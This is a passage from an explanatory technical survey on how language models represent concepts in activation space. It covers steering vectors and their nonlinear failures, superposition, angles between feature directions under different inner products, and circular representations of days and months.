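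In the reviewer's view, the lens only approximates the directions the model uses, and the error matters more when intervening on the model than when reading from it. Removing an approximate direction leaves part of the concept behind, and compensating with a stronger intervention also amplifies the error. Interventions are even harder to interpret when the model generates long texts, because they may only change how likely the model is to write a certain word, which then affects everything after it. The reviewer rated the lens about as useful as sparse autoencoders and said it needs much less compute, but considered it better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. The replication used only 25 short prompts to estimate the Jacobian.

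Others quickly adopted the method. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, used it to interpret the outputs of single neurons. Makwana (2026), in *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, made steering vectors for the small model Qwen3-1.7B from the directions of a few relevant tokens. The vectors worked well for simple behaviour such as writing in capitals but were unreliable for behaviour that a few words can't describe, as one would expect from a lens restricted to single tokens.

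### One vector for four tasks

The swaps suggest that a direction can keep its meaning across many questions. In November 2026, John Hewitt of Columbia University published two experiments on common language models in which directions behave very differently.

In the first, Hewitt used gradient descent to find one vector $v$ and four strengths such that

$$h + \alpha_1 v, \quad h + \alpha_2 v, \quad h + \alpha_3 v, \quad h + \alpha_4 v$$

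each steer the model towards a different task and not towards the other three. One of the tasks is negative sentiment. If a more intense feature only makes its vector longer, as Olah's second criterion requires, then lengthening a negative-sentiment vector should produce more negative sentiment. With Hewitt's vector it produces a different task.

In the second, Hewitt found two vectors, $v_1$ and $v_2$, that each steer a model toward a different task, but whose sum steers it toward a third, unrelated task. This violates Olah's first criterion, that adding the vectors for two features should make the model do both things.

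Results like these are possible because the layers after the intervention are nonlinear. Let $s$ be the distance that someone has moved an activation along $v$, and suppose that three later neurons with ReLU functions combine to give

$$f(s) = \text{ReLU}(s - 1) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(s - 2) + \text{ReLU}(s - 3)$$

This equals 1 at $s = 2$ and 0 at $s = 1$ and for all $s \geq 3$. Anything that depends on $f$ happens only when the vector has about the right length, and several such functions could assign different stretches of one line to different tasks. A sum of two vectors can likewise have an effect that neither vector has alone. A neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(x + y - 1.5)$ outputs zero at $(1, 0)$ and at $(0, 1)$, but 0.5 at their sum, $(1, 1)$. Gradient descent found places where the existing layers of Hewitt's models already behaved in a comparable way, although nobody built the models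 to contain such functions.

A defender of the linear representation hypothesis can object that such vectors are unnatural. The hypothesis concerns features that the network represents when it processes text, whereas Hewitt used an optimiser to search a space of thousands of dimensions for a vector with the property he wanted. On this view, the four-task vector is a product of that search and not one of the network's features.

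Hewitt disagrees that other steering vectors are more natural. An average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is also an odd object, and vectors found by gradient descent steer better than differences of means while preserving the text's quality. He asks anyone who relies on the distinction to define naturalness precisely and show that the definition excludes his examples, though he grants that such a definition may exist.

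The objection limits what the experiments prove. They show that a vector can steer well without representing a feature that adds and scales, so successful steering isn't enough to identify such a feature. They don't show that features in ordinary text fail to add and scale, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear. He mainly recommends that researchers not rely on linearity and that they evaluate each intervention thoroughly.

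To settle the dispute, researchers would need to define naturalness before running the test. They could require that the altered activation stay within the range that real text produces, or that $v$ be a combination of a few dictionary directions. If gradient descent still found a four-task vector under such a restriction, the objection would be much weaker. If it never found one, defenders would have the definition Hewitt asks for. In a more direct test, without the optimiser, researchers could take differences of means for many ordinary concepts, lengthen these vectors and add them in pairs, and count how often an unrelated behaviour appears.

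Some evidence of nonlinearity doesn't depend on an optimised vector. The workspace paper replaced a country's embedding with a weighted mixture of two countries' embeddings, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by the mixture. In early layers, the activation moved steadily from one country to the other as the mixture's weights changed. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. A mixed embedding is also an artificial input, but a mixture of two ordinary words is harder to dismiss as unnatural than a vector optimised to cause abnormal behaviour.

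### Predicting when steering will work

Billa uses the logit lens to predict how well steering will work. For each layer, he measures how often the lens already gives the correct next token. Across 24 concepts, each with two possible answers, a concept's best score predicted how much steering could raise the probability of the target token. The rank correlation was between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models, where 1 means that the two orderings agree completely.

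Leaving normalisation aside, adding $\alpha v$ to the model's last activation changes a token's score by exactly $\alpha\, v \cdot u_t$, where $u_t$ is the token's column of the unembedding. A vector added there therefore promotes a token if it points towards that token's column. If the vector is added at an earlier layer, the layers that follow can alter it. In Gemma-2-2B, a linear probe was over 93% accurate at every layer, but steering at early layers had no effect. Adding a Paris vector at layer 22 made the model complete "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", but adding it at layer 13, the middle of the network, had no effect.

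These correlations somewhat overstate how well the lens predicts the effect of steering. Concepts that the lens can't read at all and steering can't change raise the correlation, but they don't help anyone choose among the rest. Without those concepts, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B, though it stayed above 0.8 in Llama-8B and two Qwen models. The method can pick the wrong layer. For geography questions in Gemma-2-2B, steering at the recommended layer had 0.1% of the effect of steering at the best one. It can also miss cases where a word is already likely, which leaves steering less room to raise its probability. The lens read gender well, but steering hardly raised the probability of "she", which was already about 0.4.

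Billa's results seem to conflict with the finding that steering for sentiment works best in the middle layers, perhaps because he measured the probability of a single next token. This measure favours vectors that already point towards that token's column. That advantage should matter less for sentiment, which is a property of a whole response. The Jacobian lens corrects for what the later layers do to a vector. This may be why Anthropic's swaps worked in layers where Billa's differences of means failed, although the two groups studied different models.

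For dictionary directions, researchers at Anthropic reported in May 2026 that a feature's connections to later features help explain what happens when it is suppressed. They found two features in one model that both responded to the word "green" and raised the probability of green-related tokens. When the model was asked about the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the second left it unchanged. The second feature connected mainly to later features for the numerical codes that programmers use for colours. When the researchers asked for the code for green and suppressed the second feature, the model gave the code for blue.

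They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt, and they asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely they were to be that one. A perfect ranking scores 0, and random guessing would average 0.5. The model scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each feature most, 0.381 when it also saw the downstream connections, and 0.355 when it saw the tokens that each feature promotes as well. Labelling features from their top-activating texts, which is the usual method, was therefore hardly better than guessing at this task, and the connections helped only modestly.

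Changing two measures of what seems to be one concept can also require different vectors. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four models with vectors from nine extraction methods while the models either answered questionnaires about risk-taking or performed tasks that involved risk. The directions that changed the models' self-reports were largely separate from those that changed their behavior.

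Even a good steering vector for a well-defined concept works on some inputs and fails on others. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute this to overlap between concepts. For a given input, they take the vector from its current representation to one that expresses the target concept, and treat it as the axis of a cylinder. This axis is the sum of contributions from many concepts, whose sideways parts cancel out. Suppose the target concept contributes $(0.8, 0.6)$ and everything else contributes $(0.8, -0.6)$, so the axis is $(1.6, 0)$. The steering vectors $(1, 0.3)$ and $(1, -0.3)$ both make an angle of about 17 degrees with the axis, but the first leans towards the target concept and the second away from it. According to Gao and colleagues, the first should produce the concept sooner. They call the favourable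 sideways directions sensitive sectors, which differ between inputs.

They tested the idea on 100 concepts in Gemma-2B and LLaMA2-7B. When they shrank the sideways part of a steering vector, the concept needed a stronger push to appear, but the text stayed coherent for longer. They also proved that, if there are more concepts than dimensions, the axis and the steering vector aren't enough to determine which sectors are sensitive. Consistent with this, inputs with similar axes didn't respond more similarly to steering (correlation −0.03). That result only weakly supports the cylinder in particular, since any important cause of variation that the axis doesn't capture would produce it too. The theory still assumes that concepts are fixed directions that add, which makes Hewitt's first vector hard to explain. Lengthening a vector increases every concept's contribution in the same proportion,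 so the first task should become stronger instead of giving way to a second.

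## What does a right angle between two directions show?

Gao and colleagues explain why steering fails on some inputs by supposing that concepts overlap in activation space. If they do, changing one concept disturbs others. Directions at right angles avoid this problem, because adding one to an activation leaves the reading along the other unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes orthogonal directions as eliminating "cross-talk". People therefore often take a right angle between two concepts' directions as a sign that the network keeps the concepts separate, and that one can read or change either without affecting the other.

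The directions that researchers find for independent features often aren't orthogonal. Bau compares two explanations. Elhage and colleagues argue that networks have more features than dimensions, so the features have to share dimensions. Park and colleagues argue that the features are orthogonal if one measures angles in the right way.

### Random directions are nearly orthogonal

Before explaining why two directions are or aren't at right angles, it helps to know what angle to expect by chance. Suppose each of a vector's $d$ entries is $+1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$, decided by a coin flip. The vector has length 1. The dot product of two such vectors is a sum of $d$ terms, each of them $+1/d$ or $-1/d$ at random. These mostly cancel, and the typical size of what remains is

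$$\sqrt{d} \times \frac{1}{d} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

LLaMA-2-7B has activations of 4,096 numbers, so the typical cosine between two random directions is 1/64, or about 0.016. This corresponds to an angle less than one degree away from a right angle. About 95% of random pairs are within 1.8 degrees of a right angle, compared with 2% of random pairs in a plane.

A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 exactly orthogonal directions, but far more that are nearly orthogonal. Garg and colleagues use a standard bound, in which the chance that a random pair of directions has a cosine beyond $\pm\mu$ is at most $2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. For $d = 4{,}096$ and $\mu = 0.1$, the bound is about 2.6 in a billion, so almost 28,000 directions can fit with every pair between 84 and 96 degrees apart. Doubling the number of dimensions squares this figure, to about 780 million.

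An angle of 89 degrees between the directions for two concepts is therefore what we would expect if the directions were unrelated to each other or to the concepts. A cosine of 0.3 is much more informative, because it is about 19 times the typical size. But this baseline assumes that all directions are equally likely. If a few coordinates are much larger than the others, as they are in some trained residual streams, unrelated activations can have large cosines too. Measuring the angles between random pairs of vectors from the model itself gives a safer baseline.

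### Storing more features than dimensions

Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks use these nearly orthogonal directions to store more features than they have dimensions. They called this superposition. When one feature is active, it interferes with others by slightly changing their readings. Storing the extra features can be worth this interference if features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active. Most sentences don't refer to Martin Luther King, for example, so a direction for him would seldom interfere with anything.

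They tested the idea on networks small enough to understand completely. The input $x$ is an artificial list of feature strengths. Each strength is zero with probability $S$, called the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter vector $h$ and then tries to recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Each column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction along which the model stores feature $i$, and also reads it, because the second step uses the same matrix. Training minimises the squared errors $(x_i - x'_i)^2$, each weighted by the feature's importance.

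The simplest case has two features and one dimension. The network can store the features in opposite directions, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$. If only the first feature is active, with strength 0.7, then $h = 0.7$, and reading $h$ along the two directions gives 0.7 and −0.7. The ReLU turns the second value into zero, so both values are correct. If both features have strength 0.7, then $h = 0$ and the network loses both. But if each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the other, both are active in only one input in 400.

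Without the ReLU, the reading of −0.7 would remain as an error. Elhage and colleagues use this to explain why a version of the network without the ReLU never used superposition. That version stored as many features as it had dimensions, at right angles to one another, and left out the rest. With the ReLU, negative interference causes no error when only one feature is active. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) likewise associates harmful interference with positive dot products, which make a feature seem active when it isn't.

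The next case has five features, some more important than others, and two dimensions. The arrangement depended on the sparsity:

| Sparsity | Chance that two or more features are active | What the network stored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100% | The two most important features, at right angles |
| 80% | 26% | Four features, in two opposite pairs |
| 90% | 8% | All five, at the corners of a pentagon |

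In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and the others are 144 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero. A negative offset $b$ can remove the two readings of 0.31, but it also lowers the correct reading, and the network's vectors are longer to compensate.

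Elhage and colleagues also measured what fraction of a dimension each feature gets:

$$D_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^2}{\sum_j \|W_j\|^2 \cos^2\theta_{ij}}$$

Here $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between $W_i$ and $W_j$, and the sum includes feature $i$ itself. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, one of two features pointing in opposite directions scores 1/2, and one of five arranged in a regular pentagon scores 2/5. "Toy Models of Superposition" reports that in networks trained with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at a few such fractions, which corresponded to triangles, tetrahedra and other regular shapes. The paper suggests that these shapes are partly a peculiarity of the toy model. Researchers disagree about how much superposition there is in real networks.

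The toy networks show that a right angle can be a sign of dependence. They tended to store two features at right angles when the features always appeared together, and in opposite directions when the features never did. Both results follow from the loss, because interference raises it most when the two features are active at the same time, so right angles help those features most. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave a network ten dimensions for two sets of ten features, and all the features in a set switched on and off together. Within each set the directions were nearly orthogonal, even though the network had twice as many features as dimensions.

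When correlated features couldn't all be orthogonal, the networks placed them side by side. With even less room, they merged two such features, $a$ and $b$, into one, stored along $(a + b)/\sqrt{2}$. So if an image classifier followed the same pattern, its directions for fur and ears might be orthogonal because animals usually have both.

### How many features can a network read?

The number of features that fit depends on how the network reads them. Garg and colleagues consider $m$ features, of which at most $k$ are active at once, and ask how many dimensions a network needs to recover every feature's strength to within a fixed error. Apart from constant factors, the answers are

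$$d \approx k \log\frac{m}{k} \ \text{ for nonlinear decoding}, \qquad d \approx k^2 \log m \ \text{ for linear probes}$$

The first is a classical result from compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that recovers sparse signals from few measurements. The decoder looks at all the lists of strengths that would produce the observed activation, and picks the list whose absolute values have the smallest sum. The second is their own result. They prove that $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough for linear probes and that at least about $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$ are necessary. For a million features, and leaving out the constants, the formulas give:

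| Active features | Nonlinear decoding | Linear probes, lower bound | Linear probes, upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 115 | 500 | 1,382 |
| 20 | 216 | 1,445 | 5,526 |

The constants could change all these numbers, so only their growth is meaningful. Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles what a nonlinear decoder needs but can quadruple what linear probes need.

The $k^2$ comes from adding up the interference. If each active feature shifts a reading by at most $\mu$, $k$ of them can shift it by up to $k\mu$. To keep the total below an error $\varepsilon$, the cosines must be below $\varepsilon/k$. Random directions have cosines of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so $d$ must be at least about $k^2/\varepsilon^2$. The factor $\log m$ appears because all $m$ features must meet the limit.

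These guarantees hold for every combination of active features, including the worst. Suppose 100 features of strength 1 are active in 4,096 dimensions, each with a cosine of $\pm 1/64$ to the feature being read. If all the signs agree, they shift the reading by about 1.6, which is more than the feature's own strength, but if the signs are random, the typical shift is about 0.16. A network that still works well with occasional errors may therefore need fewer dimensions than the theorem requires.

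A neuron works like a linear probe, but also adds an offset and applies an activation function. Garg and colleagues prove that these additions don't help much. If the activation function is increasing and the neuron's output is higher whenever a feature is present, then the linear probe's output must be higher too. A decoder that needs fewer dimensions would have to take more than one neuron-like step.

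With either kind of decoding, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions if $k$ is fixed. But a network can't necessarily use every stored feature that a linear probe can read. A layer with 10,000 neurons takes only 10,000 linear readings, so it can't give each of a million features its own neuron.

### Storing along one vector and reading along another

The toy networks used the same vector to store a feature and to read it, but a real network needn't do this. Suppose a network stores whether a text is in French along $a_1 = (1, 0)$ and whether it is about music along $a_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. The cosine between these storage vectors is 0.6, so they are 53 degrees apart. A text with French at strength 2 and music at strength 1 has the activation

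$$h = 2 \times (1, 0) + 1 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6,\ 0.8)$$

Reading along the storage vectors gives 2.6 for French and 2.2 for music, and both are wrong. Now take the probes $b_1 = (1, -0.75)$ and $b_2 = (0, 1.25)$:

$$b_1 \cdot h = 2.6 - 0.6 = 2, \qquad b_2 \cdot h = 1.25 \times 0.8 = 1$$

Both readings are exactly right, and they would be right for any other strengths, because each probe has a dot product of 1 with its own feature's storage vector and 0 with the other's:

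| | Storage vector for French, $(1, 0)$ | Storage vector for music, $(0.6, 0.8)$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe for French, $(1, -0.75)$ | 1 | 0 |
| Probe for music, $(0, 1.25)$ | 0 | 1 |

Interventions work just as well. Adding three copies of $(0.6, 0.8)$ raises the music reading from 1 to 4 and leaves the French reading at 2, although the two storage vectors are far from orthogonal. Garg and colleagues' central point about geometry is that interference depends on the angle between one feature's probe and another feature's storage vector, and isn't determined by the angle between the two storage vectors.

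Such probes always exist if no storage vector is a linear combination of the others, which requires at least as many dimensions as features. However, they are more sensitive to noise because they are longer. The two probes above have length 1.25, so random noise in the activation affects them 25% more than it would affect a probe of length 1. If the storage vectors were only 5 degrees apart, the probes would need a length of about 11.5, and a small amount of noise could outweigh the feature's value in the reading.

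Garg and colleagues push this further. In four dimensions, let

$$a_1 = (1, 0, 3, 0), \quad a_2 = (0, 1, 3, 0), \quad b_1 = (1, 0, 0, 3), \quad b_2 = (0, 1, 0, 3)$$

The storage vectors have a cosine of 0.9 with each other, and so do the probes. Each probe has a cosine of only 0.1 with its own storage vector. Yet $b_1 \cdot a_1 = b_2 \cdot a_2 = 1$ and $b_1 \cdot a_2 = b_2 \cdot a_1 = 0$, so each probe reads its own feature perfectly. Someone who looked only at the angles would wrongly conclude that the network could hardly tell the two features apart, and that the probes had found something other than the stored features. Nearly the same arrangement provably works for large numbers of features in superposition.

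Such arrangements need long vectors. If the storage vectors and probes all have lengths close to 1 and the error is small, each probe has to point almost the same way as its storage vector, and different features have to be nearly orthogonal. The usual reading of right angles is therefore correct under these conditions, which researchers can check. The conditions are also relevant to sparse autoencoders, which learn one vector for detecting each feature and another for writing it back. Researchers have been unsure which of the two is the feature's true direction. In this framework, the detecting vector is the feature's probe and the writing vector is its storage vector, and neither is more truly the feature's direction than the other.

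### An inner product from the vocabulary

Park and colleagues give the other answer to Bau's question. An inner product is a rule for multiplying two vectors that determines lengths and angles, and the ordinary dot product is only one of many. They argue that training gives no reason to prefer it. At the last layer, one could multiply every unembedding vector by any invertible matrix $A$, and every final activation by the inverse of $A$'s transpose. This can change the angles between unembedding vectors, but every token's score and probability stays the same.

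They therefore choose a causal inner product, which is one that makes every pair of causally separable concepts orthogonal. Two concepts are causally separable if either can be changed without changing the other. Language and gender are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, since a word can't be changed from English into both French and Russian at once.

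Finding it directly would require the directions of thousands of concepts. Park and colleagues get around this by assuming that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. If someone draws a word at random from the vocabulary and learns that it is French, for instance, they should learn little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to the formula

$$\langle u, v \rangle_C = u^{\top}\,\text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,v$$

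where $\text{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance matrix of the vocabulary's unembedding vectors, which records how much they vary in each direction. The assumption doesn't fully determine the inner product. It leaves one free number per dimension, and they set all of these to 1 for convenience.

Using this formula is equivalent to rescaling the space until the unembedding vectors vary equally in every direction, which statisticians call whitening. Suppose the variance is 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no correlation. The vectors $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$ have an ordinary dot product of 3 and are 53 degrees apart. But their causal inner product is

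$$\frac{2 \times 2}{4} + \frac{1 \times (-1)}{1} = 0$$

so they count as orthogonal.

Park and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-2-7B with 27 concepts, including verb forms, plurals, male-female pairs and translations. They estimated each concept's direction by averaging the differences between the unembedding vectors of its word pairs. For every concept except the relation between things and their parts, the difference for one pair lined up with the direction computed from the remaining pairs much better than the differences between randomly chosen words did. Analogy tests on word embeddings also gave poor results for the relation between things and their parts.

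Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product. The clearest exceptions were groups of related concepts, such as the verb forms and the language pairs. To the researchers' surprise, the ordinary dot product gave a similar result in LLaMA-2, though with some unwanted overlaps. For example, the direction from common words to rare ones overlapped with many concepts that should have been separable from it. In Gemma-2B, only the causal inner product reflected the concepts' meanings.

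The near-zero values are weak evidence, because unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions would also give them. The groups look more convincing, but some of that pattern could come from the word lists. For example, the concepts "accept" to "accepts" and "accept" to "accepted" both start from "accept". If the three words had orthogonal unembedding vectors of length 1, with no grammatical structure, the two difference vectors would still have a dot product of 1 and lengths of $\sqrt{2}$, giving a cosine of 0.5.

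They also steered the model by adding a male-to-female vector to the last activation for prompts such as "Long live the". This made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but didn't change how likely "King" was relative to "king". The second result isn't separate evidence, because at the last layer the effect on capitalisation is exactly proportional to the causal inner product between the gender vector and the difference between "King" and "king". If the two are nearly orthogonal, the effect has to be small.

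Bau suspects gaps in the assumptions behind the proofs. He notes that his group has made similar corrections using the covariance of a layer's inputs instead of the unembedding, and asks whether the two methods are equivalent.

### Hierarchies, real and invented

The method needs pairs of opposites such as male and female, but many concepts, such as "animal", have no natural opposite. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended it by giving each such concept a vector of its own. They predicted that the vector for a general concept should be orthogonal to the step from it to a more specific one:

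$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0$$

For example, "animal" could be at $(1, 0)$ and "mammal" at $(1, 1)$. Moving from "animal" to "mammal" makes the concept more specific without making it more or less of an animal. They also predicted that the members of a category, such as mammals, birds and fish, form the corners of a polytope, a shape such as a triangle or tetrahedron. They tested the theory in Gemma and LLaMA-3 on more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in hierarchies.

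In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) ran the same code on concepts for which the theory does not predict this geometry. The vectors for five made-up categories, each a list of roughly a hundred unrelated objects, showed the same right angles and formed the same polytopes. The vectors for joy and sadness were also orthogonal, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. The animal categories still passed the test when the researchers replaced Gemma's unembedding matrix with random numbers.

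They trace the right angles to whitening and to the number of dimensions. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all the tokens' vectors exactly orthogonal, and then any invented hierarchy would pass. Take a vocabulary of six letters whose vectors lie along six axes. Declare that a, b and c are "bleggs" and that a is also a "lant", and represent each category by the average of its members:

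$$\ell_{\text{blegg}} = \left(\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{1}{3}, 0, 0, 0\right), \qquad \ell_{\text{lant}} - \ell_{\text{blegg}} = \left(\tfrac{2}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3}, 0, 0, 0\right)$$

The dot product is $\tfrac{2}{9} - \tfrac{1}{9} - \tfrac{1}{9} = 0$, as the theory predicts for "animal" and "mammal". Real models have more tokens than dimensions, so the vectors can't all be exactly orthogonal. But in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions, the typical cosine between random vectors is only about 1/45, and the published results are mostly no closer to zero than that. Polytopes are just as easy to get from random vectors. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and in 2,048 dimensions a random point almost never lies inside the shape formed by the others.

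There is a reply, which Lee and colleagues discuss and find weak. The cosine between $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ and the step to "mammal" is close to zero, but if one replaces "animal" with a random vector $r$, it isn't. The trouble is that a random vector fails for a trivial reason. If $\ell_{\text{mammal}}$ and $r$ are orthogonal and have length 1, then

$$r \cdot (\ell_{\text{mammal}} - r) = 0 - 1 = -1$$

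which is a cosine of about −0.71. The real parent avoids this because words for mammals are also words for animals, so the two vectors have a part in common. The invented bleggs and lants have the same advantage.

Golechha and colleagues also object that researchers can't steer in both directions if opposites are orthogonal. This objection seems less serious. If joy is at $(1, 0)$ and sadness at $(0, 1)$, adding $(1, -1)$ moves an activation from sadness towards joy, and subtracting it does the reverse.

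Their results show only that these tests can't detect hierarchical structure. Models may still have it, and other tests might detect it. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) predicts that the directions along which a set of word vectors varies most separate the broadest branches of the hierarchy, and that directions with less variation separate finer branches. The prediction held for word2vec and extended to large language models. We wouldn't expect random vectors to vary in that order. The paper concludes that the hierarchical geometry is real but needn't come from exactly orthogonal concept directions. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) addresses a different limitation of the earlier method, which handles only single-token concepts. It fits linear maps from a specific concept, such as Babe Ruth,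 at one layer to a general one, such as baseball player, at a later layer.

### Angles depend on coordinates

The freedom that Park and colleagues found at the last layer raises a more general problem. Return to the storage vectors for French and music, $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and apply the matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.75 \\ 0 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

to every activation. The storage vectors become $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, which are orthogonal. The activation $(2.6, 0.8)$ becomes $(2, 1)$, so its coordinates are now the strengths of the two features. To give the same readings as before, the probes have to change by the inverse of $A$'s transpose, and they also become $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. The two storage vectors were 53 degrees apart and the two probes 127 degrees apart. Now both angles are 90 degrees, and every reading is the same.

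The rows of $A$ are the original probes. Whenever perfect linear probes exist, using them as coordinates makes the storage vectors orthogonal. For any 27 concepts in 4,096 dimensions, some inner product therefore makes their directions orthogonal, as long as none is a linear combination of the others, so finding one is not a discovery. Park and colleagues did something harder by computing theirs from the whole vocabulary rather than from the 27 concepts. The objection is that whitening makes nearly all other directions orthogonal too.

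No change of coordinates can make three directions in a plane orthogonal to one another. So the two answers to Bau's question are compatible. A good choice of inner product could explain why a few dozen independent concepts don't look orthogonal, but it couldn't remove superposition from a network with more features than dimensions.

Yao and colleagues sort common measurements by which changes of coordinates leave them alone:

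| Quantity | Changes that leave it alone |
| --- | --- |
| A probe's reading of an activation or storage vector | Any invertible linear change, if the probe changes to match |
| The number of dimensions that a set of directions spans | Any invertible linear change |
| The angle between two storage vectors | Rotations, reflections and uniform scaling |
| The length of a steering vector | Rotations and reflections |

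How much this matters depends on where in the network one measures. An attention head uses its queries and keys only to compute their dot products, $q \cdot k$. If an engineer applied $A$ to all the keys and the inverse of its transpose to all the queries, by changing the weight matrices that produce them, the model would compute exactly the same function, so the angle between two keys is arbitrary. Suppose two keys are at $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ and a query is at $(1, 1)$, which gives attention scores of 1 and 1.4. After the change, the keys are at $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the query is at $(1, 1.4)$, and the scores are still 1 and 1.4.

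Many current models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys two coordinates at a time according to their position in the text. This rules out the matrix $A$, but Yao and colleagues show that one can still scale each pair of coordinates separately. The keys $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(1, 0, -1, 0)$ are orthogonal. Doubling the first pair of coordinates in every key and halving it in every query does not change the scores, but it raises the cosine between these two keys from 0 to 0.6.

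The choice can have practical effects. KeyDiff, a method for saving memory when a model reads long texts, decides which stored keys to delete by the cosines between them. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that it works. But two sets of weights that compute the same function could lead it to delete different tokens, so the cosines can't explain what the function does. They suggest comparing two keys by how differently they affect attention, averaged over the queries the model actually produces:

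$$d(k_1, k_2)^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[(q \cdot k_1 - q \cdot k_2)^2\big]$$

This distance is the same in all the permitted coordinates.

Angles in the residual stream are less arbitrary. The change to the queries and keys happens inside the attention head and doesn't affect the stream. One can rotate the stream, but rotations preserve angles. Stretching it along one axis would generally change the model's output, because the normalisation steps depend on the ordinary scale of each coordinate. Even so, the angle between two storage vectors doesn't determine whether later layers can read the features separately.

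Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a trained model are facts about that model, since training produces one particular set of weights, even if other weights could have done the same job. But they argue that anyone who draws a more general conclusion from such an angle has to show that it stays the same when the model is retrained from a different random start. They say researchers rarely do this.

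## Are some concepts stored as circles and curves?

A direction suits a property that comes in amounts, such as how strongly a text is about music, but it suits the days of the week less well. If a network placed the days in order along a line, Sunday and Monday would be at opposite ends, even though Monday follows Sunday. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place the days around a circle. Researchers use the term "feature manifold" for a curve or surface, like this circle, along which a represented quantity varies.

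### Days and months on circles

Engels and colleagues looked for irreducible features. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift of the coordinates can split it into parts that are independent or parts that are never active together. A circle is irreducible because, however we rotate the axes, knowing a point's first coordinate leaves at most two possible values for its second. Real activations are noisy, so the researchers score how close a feature comes to splitting in either way.

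The researchers found the circles with sparse autoencoders, which describe each activation with as few directions as possible. Two axes are enough to describe a circle, but most points on it need both. An autoencoder can use fewer directions per point by learning many directions around the circle, each covering a small part of it. Seven evenly spaced directions would have a cosine of 0.62 between neighbours, whereas unrelated directions usually have cosines near zero. So the researchers grouped the learned directions by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and scored the results. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days, months and years of the twentieth century were all in the top 28. The researchers couldn't interpret most of the other high-scoring groups, and they don't know whether such features are rare or just hard to recognise.

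The radius of these circles varies with the feature's intensity, so the full shape is closer to a cone. The days of the week can therefore still meet Olah's two criteria, that features add together and that a feature's intensity changes only the length of its vector.

To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is":

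| Model | Correct on days | Correct on months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 also has the circles, but it did no better than random guessing among the days or months, so a model can evidently have the circles without being able to do the calculation.

For the two larger models, the researchers fitted a linear map $P$ from the activation at the starting day to a point on a circle:

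$$Ph \approx \left(\cos\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the number of the day. They then moved this point to a different day and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts, which removed any other information about the day at that position. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The effect faded at layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day to the last token.

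The researchers also tested points inside and outside the circle in Mistral. The answers implied that the model uses a point's angle to determine the day. Phrases such as "very early on Tuesday" corresponded to points between the days, in this case shifted from Tuesday towards Monday.

These experiments show that the circle encodes the starting day, but not that the model adds two days to it by rotating the circle. Feucht and colleagues reported in 2026 that Llama reasons about cyclic concepts with base-10 addition, so it may do ordinary arithmetic with a day that it stores on a circle.

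### Counting characters towards the end of a line

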